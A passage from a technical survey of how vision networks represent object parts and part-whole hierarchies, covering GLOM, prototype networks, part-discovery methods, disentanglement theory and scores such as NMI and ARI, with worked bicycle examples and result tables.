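
A single phase puts each feature in one group, so it can separate two overlapping bicycles but can't also place a spoke inside a wheel inside a bicycle. A tree needs a further code for the levels, and *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* (Modi and Rawat, 2026) proposes one. Within a level, the vectors of a group point the same way. Between levels, a part's vector and its whole's vector keep a constant angle, called a canonical lock, even if both rotate. If the angle were zero, part and whole would point the same way and the levels would be indistinguishable.

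Modi and Rawat's demonstrations use small sets of artificial vectors. A network repeatedly adjusted three vectors representing parts while the vector representing the whole stayed fixed. The parts settled at right angles to the whole after about 30 steps from one starting arrangement and 60 from another. This is weak evidence that the angle carries information about parthood, because random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles anyway. With 2,048 entries, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$, where 0 is an exact right angle. Modi and Rawat raise this objection themselves and reply that a network could learn any angle its designers choose, but they don't show that different part-whole relations produce different angles.

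### A face with five levels

Modi and Rawat also present a photograph of a face divided at five levels, which looks like what GLOM was meant to produce. Their network produces a vector for every location at every level. A bottom-up network and a top-down network then adjust the vectors of neighbouring levels until they fit together. The image shows eyebrows, eyes and lips at the finest level and only face and background at the coarsest.

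Modi and Rawat defined the levels through labels. They started with 11 categories, such as left eyebrow, nose and hair, and chose which ones merge at each step, giving 7, 5, 3 and finally 2 categories. They trained five classifiers, one per level, to predict these categories. The left eyebrow becomes "eyebrows", then "upper face", then "face", and the same links apply to every face. The network learns where the categories are in a new photograph, but not what the parts are or which whole each belongs to.

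A much simpler system could produce the same tree. An ordinary network could label each pixel with one of the 11 finest-level categories, and a lookup table could supply the labels for the coarser levels. Any pixel labelled correctly at the finest level would then be correct at every level.

The five-level network seems to have done worse than that on the only face with published figures. Its accuracies, from the finest level to the coarsest, were 91.9%, 90.0%, 91.6%, 96.9% and 98.2%. If these are percentages of pixels, the network named the right part at the first level but the wrong whole at the second for at least 1.9% of pixels (91.9 − 90.0). At those pixels, the predicted whole isn't the parent of the predicted part. The method doesn't correct such errors because it reads each level separately and doesn't check the result against the tree.

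Modi and Rawat say that their network can learn from a single training image and reach competitive accuracy on a whole test set, but they leave the quantitative results to a later paper. They also say that an earlier version of their system wrongly assumed that transformer layers naturally encode part-whole hierarchies. This fits the earlier evidence that layers don't correspond to levels of parts, but adds little to it because they describe no experiment that supports the claim.

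### Scale instead of built-in geometry

Some researchers think part-whole structure should not be built into networks at all. Modi and Rawat contrast a geometrical school, which wants to build in part-whole hierarchies and coordinate frames, with a school that follows Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". By their account, the second school holds that researchers should stop trying to describe the contents of minds in simple terms such as objects and symmetries, and that general methods with enough data and computing power should learn whatever structure the task requires.

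Recognition results favour the second school. The gap on ImageNet is about 30 percentage points, and adding layers to a capsule network made it worse at CIFAR-10. The scores on visual anagrams also support the second school, since DINOv2 and SigLIP became sensitive to the arrangement of an object's pieces without matrices for parts or a set number of levels. Modi and Rawat themselves mention earlier work that found islands of agreement inside a video transformer trained only for recognition.

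The geometrical school's best argument is that people generalise from far fewer examples than these networks need, and a network that already had the right geometry would have less to learn. On affNIST, the capsule network did cope better with distortions it hadn't seen in training, but it did better still with equal couplings, so the parse tree does not explain the improvement.

Scale also doesn't provide the readable part-whole tree that GLOM was meant to produce. A network can recognise nearly every bicycle and still have no node that a person could read as its front wheel. A fairly simple test could show whether the special architecture helps. Researchers could attach five classifiers to an ordinary frozen transformer, train them on the same face labels, and compare the two systems on accuracy at each level and on the share of pixels whose labels form a consistent path. If the transformer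 did as well, the readable tree would come entirely from the labels rather than from the columns, locks or islands.

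## Part layers added to standard image classifiers

Capsule networks and GLOM replace most of an ordinary network. Other methods keep a standard backbone and rebuild only its last stage, so that the network has to classify images from their parts. Most of these methods learn the parts from class labels alone.

### A loss that gives each filter one part

Some of the filters that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues examined responded to both wheels on cars and legs on cows. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) tried to prevent this in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* by adding a training loss to each filter in the top convolutional layers.

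A filter's activations on one image form an $n \times n$ map. The method compares this map with $n^2$ templates, one for each place where the part could be. The template for position $\mu$ has the value

$$t_{ij} = \tau \max\Big(1 - \frac{4\,\lVert [i,j] - \mu \rVert_1}{n},\ -1\Big)$$

at position $[i,j]$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ counts steps along rows and columns and $\tau$ is a small constant. On an 8-by-8 map, the value is $\tau$ at the peak, zero two steps away, and $-\tau$ from four steps onwards. A further template, equal to $-\tau$ everywhere, stands for images of other categories. To measure how well a map $x$ fits a template $T$, the method multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

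Suppose a filter has an activation of 10 on each of a bicycle's wheels, which lie five steps apart. The template centred on the front wheel gives $10\tau - 10\tau = 0$. If the filter responded only to the front wheel, the fit would be $10\tau$. The loss is

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -\sum_T p(T) \sum_x p(x \mid T) \log \frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x \mid T)$ grows exponentially with the fit. This is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates, so it is low when each map clearly fits one template and not the others. The network also multiplies each map by the template at its peak and sets negative results to zero, which hides activations far from the peak from later layers.

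The loss makes two assumptions about parts. Zhang and colleagues treat a shape that repeats across an object as more likely to be a texture than a part, so they expect separate filters for the left and right eye, and a bicycle would need one for each wheel. They also assign every filter to a single category, so cars and trucks can't share a wheel filter, although they can share a wheel node in an And-Or graph. They leave shared parts to future work.

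The test measured how often a filter's active region overlapped a labelled part with an intersection over union above 0.2, using whichever part gave the highest rate for each filter. Averaged over filters and six kinds of animal, the rate rose from 0.495 to 0.770 in VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 in AlexNet. The labelled parts were large, with a cat's eyes, ears and nose all counted as its head. The test also used the maps after masking, so some of the rise may come from the mask rather than what the filters learned. Most of the visualised filters responded to heads, which suggests that the filters learned to detect one part many times over rather than a full range of parts.

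The effect on accuracy depended on the task. When VGG-16 had to distinguish one kind of animal from everything else in PASCAL-Part photographs, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4%, more than tripling the errors. When it had to choose among six animals, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make the rest of the learning easier. They left out residual networks such as ResNet-50, whose skip connections mix the patterns of different filters in one map, and they report no test of robustness.

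### Part templates and a model of what hides them

A filter loss does not constrain how the final classifier combines the filters. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the final classifier with a probability model of the features. For each class, the model describes which features the backbone should produce at each position if the object is there.

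The model has a dictionary of reference directions $\mu_k$, which it shares among all classes. They come from clustering feature vectors, much as the visual concepts of Wang and colleagues did, and many respond to recognisable parts such as the top of a bicycle wheel. A feature vector $f_i$ of length 1 at position $i$ fits direction $k$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\sigma\, \mu_k \cdot f_i)$. A spatial template then gives the probability of the feature for class $y$ seen from viewpoint $m$:

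$$p(f_i \mid y, m) = \sum_k \alpha^m_{i,k,y}\; p(f_i \mid \mu_k).$$

The weight $\alpha^m_{i,k,y}$ is the share of part $k$ expected at position $i$. For example, a side view of a car has high weights for tyres near the bottom corners. Each class has four templates, and training sorts the class's images among them by the spatial pattern of their parts. The templates mostly end up representing different viewpoints.

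If another object hides part of the car, the features there will fit the template badly. The model therefore has five occluder models, which describe the features of ordinary image regions containing none of the target objects and have no spatial layout. At every position, the better of the two explanations counts. Leaving out a fixed prior for occlusion, the class score is

$$s_y = \max_m \sum_i \max\big(\log p(f_i \mid y, m),\ \log p(f_i \mid \text{occluder})\big).$$

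Suppose a rubbish bin hides one of four positions on a bicycle. The log probabilities under the bicycle template are −1, −1, −1 and −9. A cart template fits all four positions moderately well, at −2.5 each, because the bin resembles the cart's box. Without an occluder model, the cart scores higher, with a total of −10 against −12 for the bicycle. If an occluder model gives −4 at every position, the −4 replaces the bicycle's −9. The bicycle's total rises to −7 while the cart's stays at −10, because the occluder model limits how much a hidden part can lower the score.

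Kortylewski and colleagues trained their networks on unobstructed photographs of vehicles and tested them on images with people, animals and other objects pasted over part of each vehicle. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ResNeXt is a residual convolutional network.

| Share of vehicle hidden | VGG-16 | VGG-16 with part templates | ResNeXt | ResNeXt with part templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
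| None | 99.2 | 97.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| 20–40% | 93.8 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| 40–60% | 79.6 | 92.5 | 76.7 | 93.0 |
| 60–80% | 62.2 | 88.1 | 55.9 | 83.3 |

This gain depends on the training as well as the architecture. Training rewards correct answers, but it also rewards the dictionary and the templates for describing the backbone's features well. Without those last two rewards, the ResNeXt version still scored 99.5% on unobstructed vehicles but only 58.3% in the hardest condition, about the same as the ordinary network. High accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't show that the templates still describe the object.

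Training an ordinary network on images of partly hidden objects gives much of the benefit of part templates. On vehicles that were 60–80% hidden in real photographs, ResNeXt scored 73.9% and the part-template version 91.8%. After both had trained on extra images with pasted obstructions, the scores were 89.0% and 91.8%. The remaining difference is two photographs out of the 73 in this test group. The part-template version still has the advantage of not needing the extra images.

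The gains are also smaller for more varied objects. On 100 ImageNet classes, a ResNeXt trained on images with patches cut out classified 97.1% of unobstructed images correctly, compared with 94.2% for the network with part templates. With 60–80% of the object hidden, the part templates raised accuracy from 10.5% to 16.0%, so both networks still failed most of the time. Kortylewski and colleagues expect that recognizing animals, whose limbs move, will require a better model.

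A template learns whatever usually appears at a position, including the sky around an aeroplane. To separate this context from the object, the researchers built a second model from features outside the labelled object boxes and reduced its weight. In detection tests on heavily obstructed vehicles in real photographs, average precision rose from 40.4 to 59.6, while removing the context altogether gave 54.4. The boxes thus provide a rough distinction between an object's parts and things that merely occur nearby, which class labels alone don't provide.

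The templates include the arrangement of parts, since the same part in the wrong position lowers the score. Each position is measured from the centre of the object, and for a given viewpoint, the model treats the positions as independent of each other. If one wheel is slightly too far left, the expected position of the frame doesn't shift left too. A deformable part model, by contrast, lets each part move, with a penalty for moving. Kortylewski and colleagues describe their model as a simple two-layer And-Or graph, with viewpoints as the alternatives.

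### Comparing patches with stored examples

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, bases each class score on comparisons with patches from training images. Its intended explanations have the form "this bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like the head of that one". Its prototypes are vectors, ten for each class, so a network for 200 bird species has 2,000. The backbone turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors $z$, and the network scores prototype $p_j$ by its closest match anywhere in the grid:

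$$g_j = \max_{z}\ \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert_2^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert_2^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. In one sparrow photograph, a prototype for the head of the correct species scored 3.954 and one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. Ignoring $\epsilon$, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class.

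Training has three stages. In the first, the last layer has fixed weights of 1 from a prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class, while the backbone and prototypes change. Besides the classification error, the loss includes two costs:

$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}} \min_z \lVert z - p_j\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}} \min_z \lVert z - p_j\rVert_2^2.$$

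Here $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the correct class of image $i$. The cluster cost, Clst, pulls at least one patch of every training image close to a prototype of the image's class. The separation cost, Sep, pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class. Without this step, a prototype could be a vector that no real patch produces, so there would be no image patch to show for it. The third stage adjusts only the weights of the last layer. Training can repeat the three stages.

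The separation cost makes prototypes less like the parts in an And-Or graph. A wheel prototype for bicycles would lie close to patches in motorbike photographs, and the cost would push it away from them. Chen and colleagues intend this because they want each prototype to be characteristic of one class. The method therefore favours details that distinguish classes over parts that classes share, so 200 species can have 200 separate head prototypes and no shared node for "head".

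Taking the maximum over the grid also discards location. A wheel prototype gives the same score whether the matching vector comes from the top or bottom of the grid. The last stage therefore treats the image as a bag of parts, although the backbone may already have encoded information about the surroundings in each vector.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review, lists the reasons people give for calling ProtoPNet interpretable by design: the last layer is linear, the decision uses only the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two. The third has to be tested empirically, because projection ensures that a prototype comes from a real patch but not that the patch shows a single part.

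Later methods added structure to the prototypes. ProtoTree (2021) arranges them in a decision tree, where each node tests whether a certain prototype is present. The branches record the order of the tests, so a saddle prototype below a wheel prototype isn't part of the wheel. ProtoArgNet (2025) is closer to an explicit object model because it combines the local matches of several prototypes into one "super-prototype" for a class. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) groups ProtoArgNet with methods that represent the arrangement of parts. The super-prototype restores some of the spatial information that ProtoPNet's maximum discards, but the only level above it is the class, and the prototypes aren't divided into smaller parts.

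### Dividing the object into a fixed set of regions

Two ProtoPNet prototypes can match the same patch, and most of the object may match no prototype. Part discovery methods instead divide the whole object into parts. PDiscoNet (van der Klis et al., 2023) assigns each position in the feature grid to one of a fixed number of parts or to the background. It averages the features over each part and classifies the image from these averages. All classes use the same parts, so part 3 might be the head of every bird.

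Class labels alone wouldn't produce useful regions, because the network could put the whole object in one part and leave the rest empty. PDiscoNet therefore adds several losses. One makes different parts have different features, and another makes each part appear in at least some images. A third requires the regions to move with the image when it is shifted or rotated. A fourth favours small, compact parts by penalising spread.

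PDiscoFormer, by Aniraj and colleagues (2024), uses a self-supervised vision transformer and drops the requirement that parts be compact. Instead, it penalises differences between the part assignments of neighbouring positions. Pardyl and colleagues, who reused its losses in DisParQ, say the losses favour regions that are coherent, confident, distinct and active.

The two spatial losses favour different parts, so the choice of loss partly determines what the parts will be before training begins. Suppose a bicycle occupies ten positions in a row, with wheels at positions 1–2 and 9–10 and the frame between them. A part that covers both wheels has an average squared distance from its centre of 16.25, while one that covers the frame has about 2.9, so a penalty on spread would discourage grouping the wheels. A penalty on differences between neighbouring positions counts boundaries, and each part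 has two, so it penalises both equally. PDiscoFormer can therefore put both wheels in one part, whereas the filter loss of Zhang and colleagues pushes them into separate filters.

Tomczyk and colleagues recently ran several of these methods on the same eleven datasets. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the methods' original versions. ProtoViT is a 2024 successor to ProtoPNet, and the last row shows a 2025 method that builds part prototypes from the features of a large pretrained network.

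| Method | Backbone | Birds (CUB) | Aircraft | Cars | PartImageNet | Mean of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | CaiT-XXS | 82.9 | 84.2 | 90.8 | 82.7 | 88.8 |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS | 82.5 | 86.1 | 90.2 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| PDiscoFormer | ViT-B | 88.8 | 50.6 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| Part prototypes on pretrained features | ViT-B | 89.2 | 91.0 | 94.2 | 88.9 | 93.7 |

ProtoPNet and ProtoViT use the same small transformer backbone, and their average accuracies differ by only half a point, so five years of changes to the prototypes have had little effect on accuracy. The two methods with the larger backbone do better on birds and on PartImageNet, but the backbone may be the reason.

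PDiscoFormer's 50.6% accuracy on aircraft probably reflects poor training rather than a limit of its parts, because the same design reached 84.7% when Tomczyk and colleagues retrained it with each part encoded separately. Their comparison doesn't include the same backbones with ordinary classifiers, so we can't tell from it how much a part layer lowers accuracy. Chen and colleagues had claimed that their prototype model was about as accurate as the same backbone without prototypes. DisParQ, which adds its parts to a frozen backbone, stayed within 2.2 percentage points of that backbone's accuracy on four datasets of similar categories, such as bird species and car models.

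### Training on parts that people have outlined

A network trained on human part labels does not need losses that encode assumptions about what a part should look like. PartImageNet, which He and colleagues released in 2022, provides outlines for 40 classes of part. Tomczyk and colleagues used only its object labels, but a network can also learn to reproduce the outlines, so that each region has a name and a boundary that people chose.

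Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier with a part layer to be more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to cause a wrong answer. One component labels the image's pixels by object part, and a very small classifier, trained jointly with it, identifies the object from those labels. At the same level of robustness, this design was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

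Kortylewski and colleagues' occluder model helps when something hides much of the object, whereas an adversarial attack leaves every part visible but disturbs the features. A gain in robustness to one therefore gives little reason to expect a gain in robustness to the other. The labels also take considerable human work, and the network can learn only the level of detail that the annotators used. If they outlined tyres but not spokes, the network won't learn a node for the spokes from their labels.

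### Part graphs without a classifier

ECO-Net makes the relations between parts more explicit than any of these classifiers do, but it finds objects without classifying them. In *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery*, Foo, Hsu and Lee (2025) get the initial parts by dividing images into regions with a 2004 segmentation algorithm by Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, instead of learning them.

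ECO-Net represents each region as a node, described by a list of vectors from the region's centre to points on its outline. This description records the region's shape but not its position in the image. An edge between two neighbouring regions stores the vector from one centre to the other. ECO-Net then searches for recurring pairs of neighbours. If a region in one image resembles a region in another, and each has a similar neighbour in a similar direction, ECO-Net treats the region and its neighbour as parts of one object. It merges overlapping pairs into larger objects and stores them in a memory, with the most frequent first.

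Checking every possible group of parts would take too long, because a graph with $|E|$ edges has $2^{|E|}$ subgraphs. Comparing only neighbouring pairs reduces the time to the order of $|P|^2 \log |P|$ for $|P|$ parts.

ECO-Net measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors, which ignores length. If a wheel lies at an offset of (30, −10) from a saddle in one image and (60, −20) in another, the two edges match perfectly. This helps when one bicycle is closer to the camera, but it also means that a normal bicycle matches one whose wheel is twice as far from the saddle as it should be. Rotation causes more trouble, because tilting a region by more than about 8 degrees drops the cosine below 0.99, the threshold for similar shapes.

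The table shows the average percentage intersection over union between discovered and labelled objects. AbsScene contains clip-art scenes, and COCO contains ordinary photographs.

| Test | ECO-Net | Best other method | ECO-Net without grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbsScene | 98.8 | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| AbsScene with overlapping objects | 90.5 | 59.5 | 51.6 |
| AbsScene with new backgrounds | 95.4 | 64.0 | 31.9 |
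| COCO | 49.7 | 35.5 | 6.8 |

Grouping by recurring arrangement clearly matters, and the results on overlapping objects suggest that the memory can fill in hidden parts. But clip art favours the method, since the same drawn parts recur with nearly the same shapes. For COCO, Foo and colleagues added features from the self-supervised network DINO to the shape descriptions, and give no score for shape alone on real photographs. On most of the other datasets, adding DINO features worsened the results, lowering the AbsScene score from 98.8 to 72.8. Foo and colleagues attribute this to less consistent discovery of an object's parts. All these scores concern whole objects, so a method can score well even if the regions it finds inside an object don't match parts such as wheels or handles.

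### Flat sets of parts

The methods supply different pieces of an explicit part-whole model.

| Method | Part | Link to the whole | Relation between parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable CNN | Filter with one active region | The filter's assigned category | None |
| Compositional network | Direction in a shared dictionary | Template weights for each class | Usual positions in a template |
| ProtoPNet | Patch from a training image | Weight from prototype to class | None |
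| PDiscoNet, PDiscoFormer | One of a fixed number of regions | Share of the object's area and evidence | None |
| ECO-Net | Segmented region | Membership of a discovered object | Direction from one part to another |

None of these models has subparts. Kortylewski and colleagues say that their model could have more layers, but that two seem to be enough for high accuracy on the datasets they used. Tomczyk and colleagues give more direct evidence with their classifier, IsoPartFormer, which nests finer parts inside six coarse ones. Adding the finer level left its accuracy on birds unchanged at 89.2%. A network that learns only from class labels gains little from representing a spoke as part of a wheel if the wheel already identifies the bicycle. A second level of parts therefore has to come from some other loss or from human part labels.

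## Whether learned parts match the parts people name

Much of the work on learned parts optimistically assumes that a network recognises objects through their parts, and that the parts most useful for recognition are the ones people have names for. If so, people will be able to interpret the parts that a method recovers from the network. Chen and colleagues made a similar claim about ProtoPNet, reporting that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show one concept. Their examples were heads of black-footed albatrosses, feet of a gull, and yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers.

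The first premise is only partly true. BagNets do well on ImageNet using only small squares of the image, and most of the filters with the greatest effect on AlexNet's answers did not respond to a part that people name.

The second premise depends on which classes the network has to tell apart. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) describes a ProtoPNet prototype that matches the wing of a chipping sparrow. The prototype must not respond to the wing of a field sparrow, which is almost the same, so "wing" is the wrong name for what it detects.

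Learned features can also divide the world differently than people do. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives "striped belly" as a concept that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A learned concept can also combine parts that people name separately, as with the visual concept that covered a car's side and front windows. Other features follow context or colour. The SAE feature that best matched "sports ball" was most active on four tennis photographs, at least one of which showed no ball. The features matched to "orange upperparts" found orange birds, but three of the top four had the orange on their undersides.

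The third premise holds only if there is one set of parts to recover and the method will find it. This may not be true even with unlimited photographs.

### Two descriptions that fit the same photographs

Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one thing in the world, such as the size of a bicycle's wheels, changes only one entry of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone. Suppose that two or more factors $\mathbf z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ vary independently and determine the images. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ with

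$$P(\mathbf z \le \mathbf u) = P(f(\mathbf z) \le \mathbf u) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost all } \mathbf u.$$

The first condition means that $f(\mathbf z)$ has the same distribution as $\mathbf z$. The second means that every entry of $f(\mathbf z)$ depends on every original factor.

For example, let $a$ be a bicycle's wheel size and $b$ its frame height, each measured from its average. Suppose they are independent and follow the same bell curve with variance 1. Now define

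$$p = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad q = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The variance of each is $(1+1)/2 = 1$ and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$, so $p$ and $q$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A network that stores $p$ and $q$ can reproduce the same range of bicycles as one that stores $a$ and $b$. But increasing $p$ makes both the wheels larger and the frame taller, so neither entry controls wheel size alone. More photographs can't show which description is right, because both predict the same photographs. The theorem also covers distributions other than bell curves.

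Unsupervised disentanglement may still be possible in practice. Locatello and colleagues point out that real images may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge on the disentangled solution. In either case, the solution depends partly on assumptions about the model and the data.

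Their experiments cast doubt on the assumptions then in use. They trained 12,600 models, using six methods on seven datasets, with six settings and 50 random starting points for each. The settings and the starting point seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. The images were mostly simple drawn shapes and pictures of toys and cars, and the factors were things like position and colour, so the results apply to parts only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because if two sets of parts let a network reproduce the same images equally well, training it to reproduce them does not favour the set that people have names for.

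### When recovery is provable

Brady and colleagues (2023) obtained a positive result by assuming more about how an image arises. They describe each object in a scene by its own group of variables, called a slot, and assume that each pixel depends on only one slot at a time. They also assume that each object is irreducible, meaning that its pixels can't be divided into two groups that vary separately. Under these assumptions, if a model reproduces the images and also lets each pixel depend on only one slot, each of its slots corresponds to exactly one object, although the order of the slots and the coding inside them may differ.

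The test for irreducibility counts the independent ways in which pixels can change. Let $J_A$ be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in group $A$ with respect to the object's variables. For every division of an object's pixels into groups $A$ and $B$,

$$\operatorname{rank} J_A + \operatorname{rank} J_B > \operatorname{rank} J_{A \cup B}.$$

Two balls that move separately fail the test for being a single object, because each can change in one way and the pair can change in two, and $1 + 1$ is not greater than 2. A rigid bicycle that can only slide sideways passes. The wheel's pixels and the frame's pixels can each change in one way, but the two together can also change in only one way, and $1 + 1$ is greater than 1. The theory therefore recovers the bicycle as one object and gives no reason to separate the wheel from the frame.

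In *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024), Brady and colleagues relaxed the requirement that different slots never affect the same pixel. They assume only that the components of one concept interact in more complex ways than the components of different concepts do. They measure complexity by higher-order derivatives of the pixels. Their proofs allow interactions between concepts up to products of two variables.

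This could in principle apply to a tree of parts. Spokes and rim might interact more strongly than wheel and frame, and wheel and frame more strongly than bicycle and road. But there would have to be a clear gap in interaction strength at every level, and parts of one object often change together. A change of camera angle, for example, moves, narrows and shades both the wheel and the frame. A model could store a separate angle for each part, but the data would rarely show one angle changing without the other. Parts that move by themselves, such as handlebars or a bird's wings, are better candidates for recovery than a car door flush with the bodywork. The experiments in both papers separate whole objects in synthetic scenes, so recovery of the parts within one object remains unproven.

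Human labels can supply the missing information, but an object can be correctly divided into parts in several ways, and a score against labels measures agreement with only one of them.

### Scores for agreement

Two common scores compare a discovered division $D$ of some pixels or patches with a labelled division $L$. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(D;L)}{H(D) + H(L)},$$

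where $H$ is the entropy of a division, in bits, and $I$ is the information that the two divisions share. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of patches. Let $p_L$ be the number of pairs with the same label, $p_D$ the number in the same discovered part, $s$ the number that are together in both, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{s - e}{\tfrac12(p_L + p_D) - e}, \qquad e = \frac{p_L\, p_D}{N},$$

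where $e$ is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. Both scores are 1 for perfect agreement, and neither depends on what the discovered parts are called.

Suppose people have labelled eight patches of a bicycle, four as wheel, two as frame and two as saddle. This gives $N = 28$ and $p_L = 6 + 1 + 1 = 8$.

| Discovered parts | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the labels | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel split into two equal parts | 0.86 | 0.59 |
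| Frame and saddle merged | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Every patch a separate part | 0.67 | 0 |

In the second row, $p_D$ and $s$ are both 4, so $e = 32/28 \approx 1.14$ and the ARI is $(4 - 1.14)/(6 - 1.14) \approx 0.59$. NMI is higher for the split and ARI is higher for the merger, so the two scores rank the mistakes differently. NMI is also 0.67 for a division that groups nothing, while ARI corrects for this.

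Even ARI can be high when a method has found no parts. Suppose a photograph has 80 patches of background, 10 of wheel and 10 of frame, and the method separates only the bicycle from the background. Then $p_L = 3{,}250$, $p_D = 3{,}350$, $s = 3{,}250$ and $N = 4{,}950$, which gives an ARI of about 0.95. Leaving the background out of the calculation removes this problem. On bird photographs, researchers often compute both scores only at labelled points, such as the beak and the tail, but the scores then don't penalise a "beak" region that spills into the sky.

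Merging labels also changes the scores. If a researcher counts frame and saddle as one part, the merged division in the table rises to 1 on both scores, although the network hasn't changed. Some merging is sensible, such as ignoring the difference between left and right wheels, but scores from papers that merge labels differently don't measure the same thing.

A third score, keypoint error, uses a linear regression to predict the positions of labelled points from the centres of the discovered parts. The error is the average distance between predicted and labelled points in new photographs, usually divided by the size of the object or image. The regression can correct any constant offset. If a discovered part is always the patch of road 40 pixels below a wheel's hub, the regression shifts its prediction up by 40 pixels and the error is zero. A low error therefore shows that a region moves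 with the object, but not that it covers the part.

### Consistency and stability of prototypes

ProtoPNet's prototypes don't divide up the whole object, so Huang and colleagues designed two other scores for them. They place a box of fixed size around the point where a prototype's activation is highest and list the labelled parts inside it. Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of test images, all from the prototype's own class, in which part $i$ falls inside the box of prototype $j$. With $M$ prototypes and a chosen threshold $\mu$, the consistency score is the share of prototypes that land on some part often enough:

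$$S_{\mathrm{con}} = \frac1M \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb 1\big\{\max_i a_{ij} \ge \mu\big\}.$$

The stability score measures how often the list of parts inside the box stays exactly the same when noise is added to each image. The noise is either random or designed to disturb the prototype's activation.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a prototype responds to a bird's eye. In 20 test photographs, its box contains the left eye 9 times and the right eye 10 times, depending on which way the bird faces. The shares are 0.45 and 0.5, so the prototype fails. If the labels didn't distinguish left from right, its share would be 19 out of 20, or 0.95, and it would pass. But if the labels also merged the beak, crown and throat into "head", a prototype that responded to different ones of these parts in different photographs would pass too.

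A box can contain a beak even when the activation peaks on a leaf beside it, so a prototype can be scored as consistent without being on the bird. A prototype that always responds to the sky can be scored as perfectly stable, because if the box contains no labelled part before or after the noise is added, the two lists of parts are both empty and therefore equal. The scores also don't measure variety, so ten prototypes that all find the same head score as well as ten that find different parts.

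Huang and colleagues conclude from these scores that existing prototype networks are not interpretable enough. Later designs score higher. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points above earlier methods on four backbones, and stability scores 11 to 23.7 points higher.

Another score, purity, is the share of a prototype's ten most similar patches that show the same labelled part. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) reports a purity of 93% for PIP-Net on bird photographs. Like the annotators' check of AlexNet's filters, purity covers only the ten best examples, though weaker matches may also affect the network's output.

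### Sparse autoencoders against human labels

Klotz and colleagues also asked whether a feature responds when someone changes the thing it supposedly represents. They trained four kinds of SAE, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features, on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the features with 312 labelled attributes of birds, such as breast pattern, and with the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO photographs.

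Their matching method allows several features to represent one attribute. It first picks the feature that best fits the labels, then another that best fits what the first missed, usually stopping at three. It counts the attribute as present if any of the chosen features is active. Suppose 10 of 100 birds have a striped breast. Feature A is active for six of them and for no other bird. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed examples and false alarms, is $12/(12 + 0 + 4) = 0.75$. Feature B is active for three of the other four and for one bird without stripes. Together they find nine, miss one and give one false alarm, so the score rises to $18/(18 + 1 + 1) = 0.9$.

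This helps when features cover different examples of the same attribute. It doesn't help with the "striped belly" that Klotz and colleagues use as motivation, because "stripes or belly" is true of nearly every bird with a visible belly. Detecting a striped belly requires both features to be active in the same place. The same is true of many other attributes of parts, such as "orange upperparts".

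The second test uses an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. A bird's breast might change from solid to spotted, or an umbrella might disappear from a street. Automatic and manual checks left 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. If a set of features represents "spotted breast", those features should switch on after the first edit, and the features for "solid breast" should switch off. The score is the average change in activation of the features for the added attribute minus the average change for the removed one.

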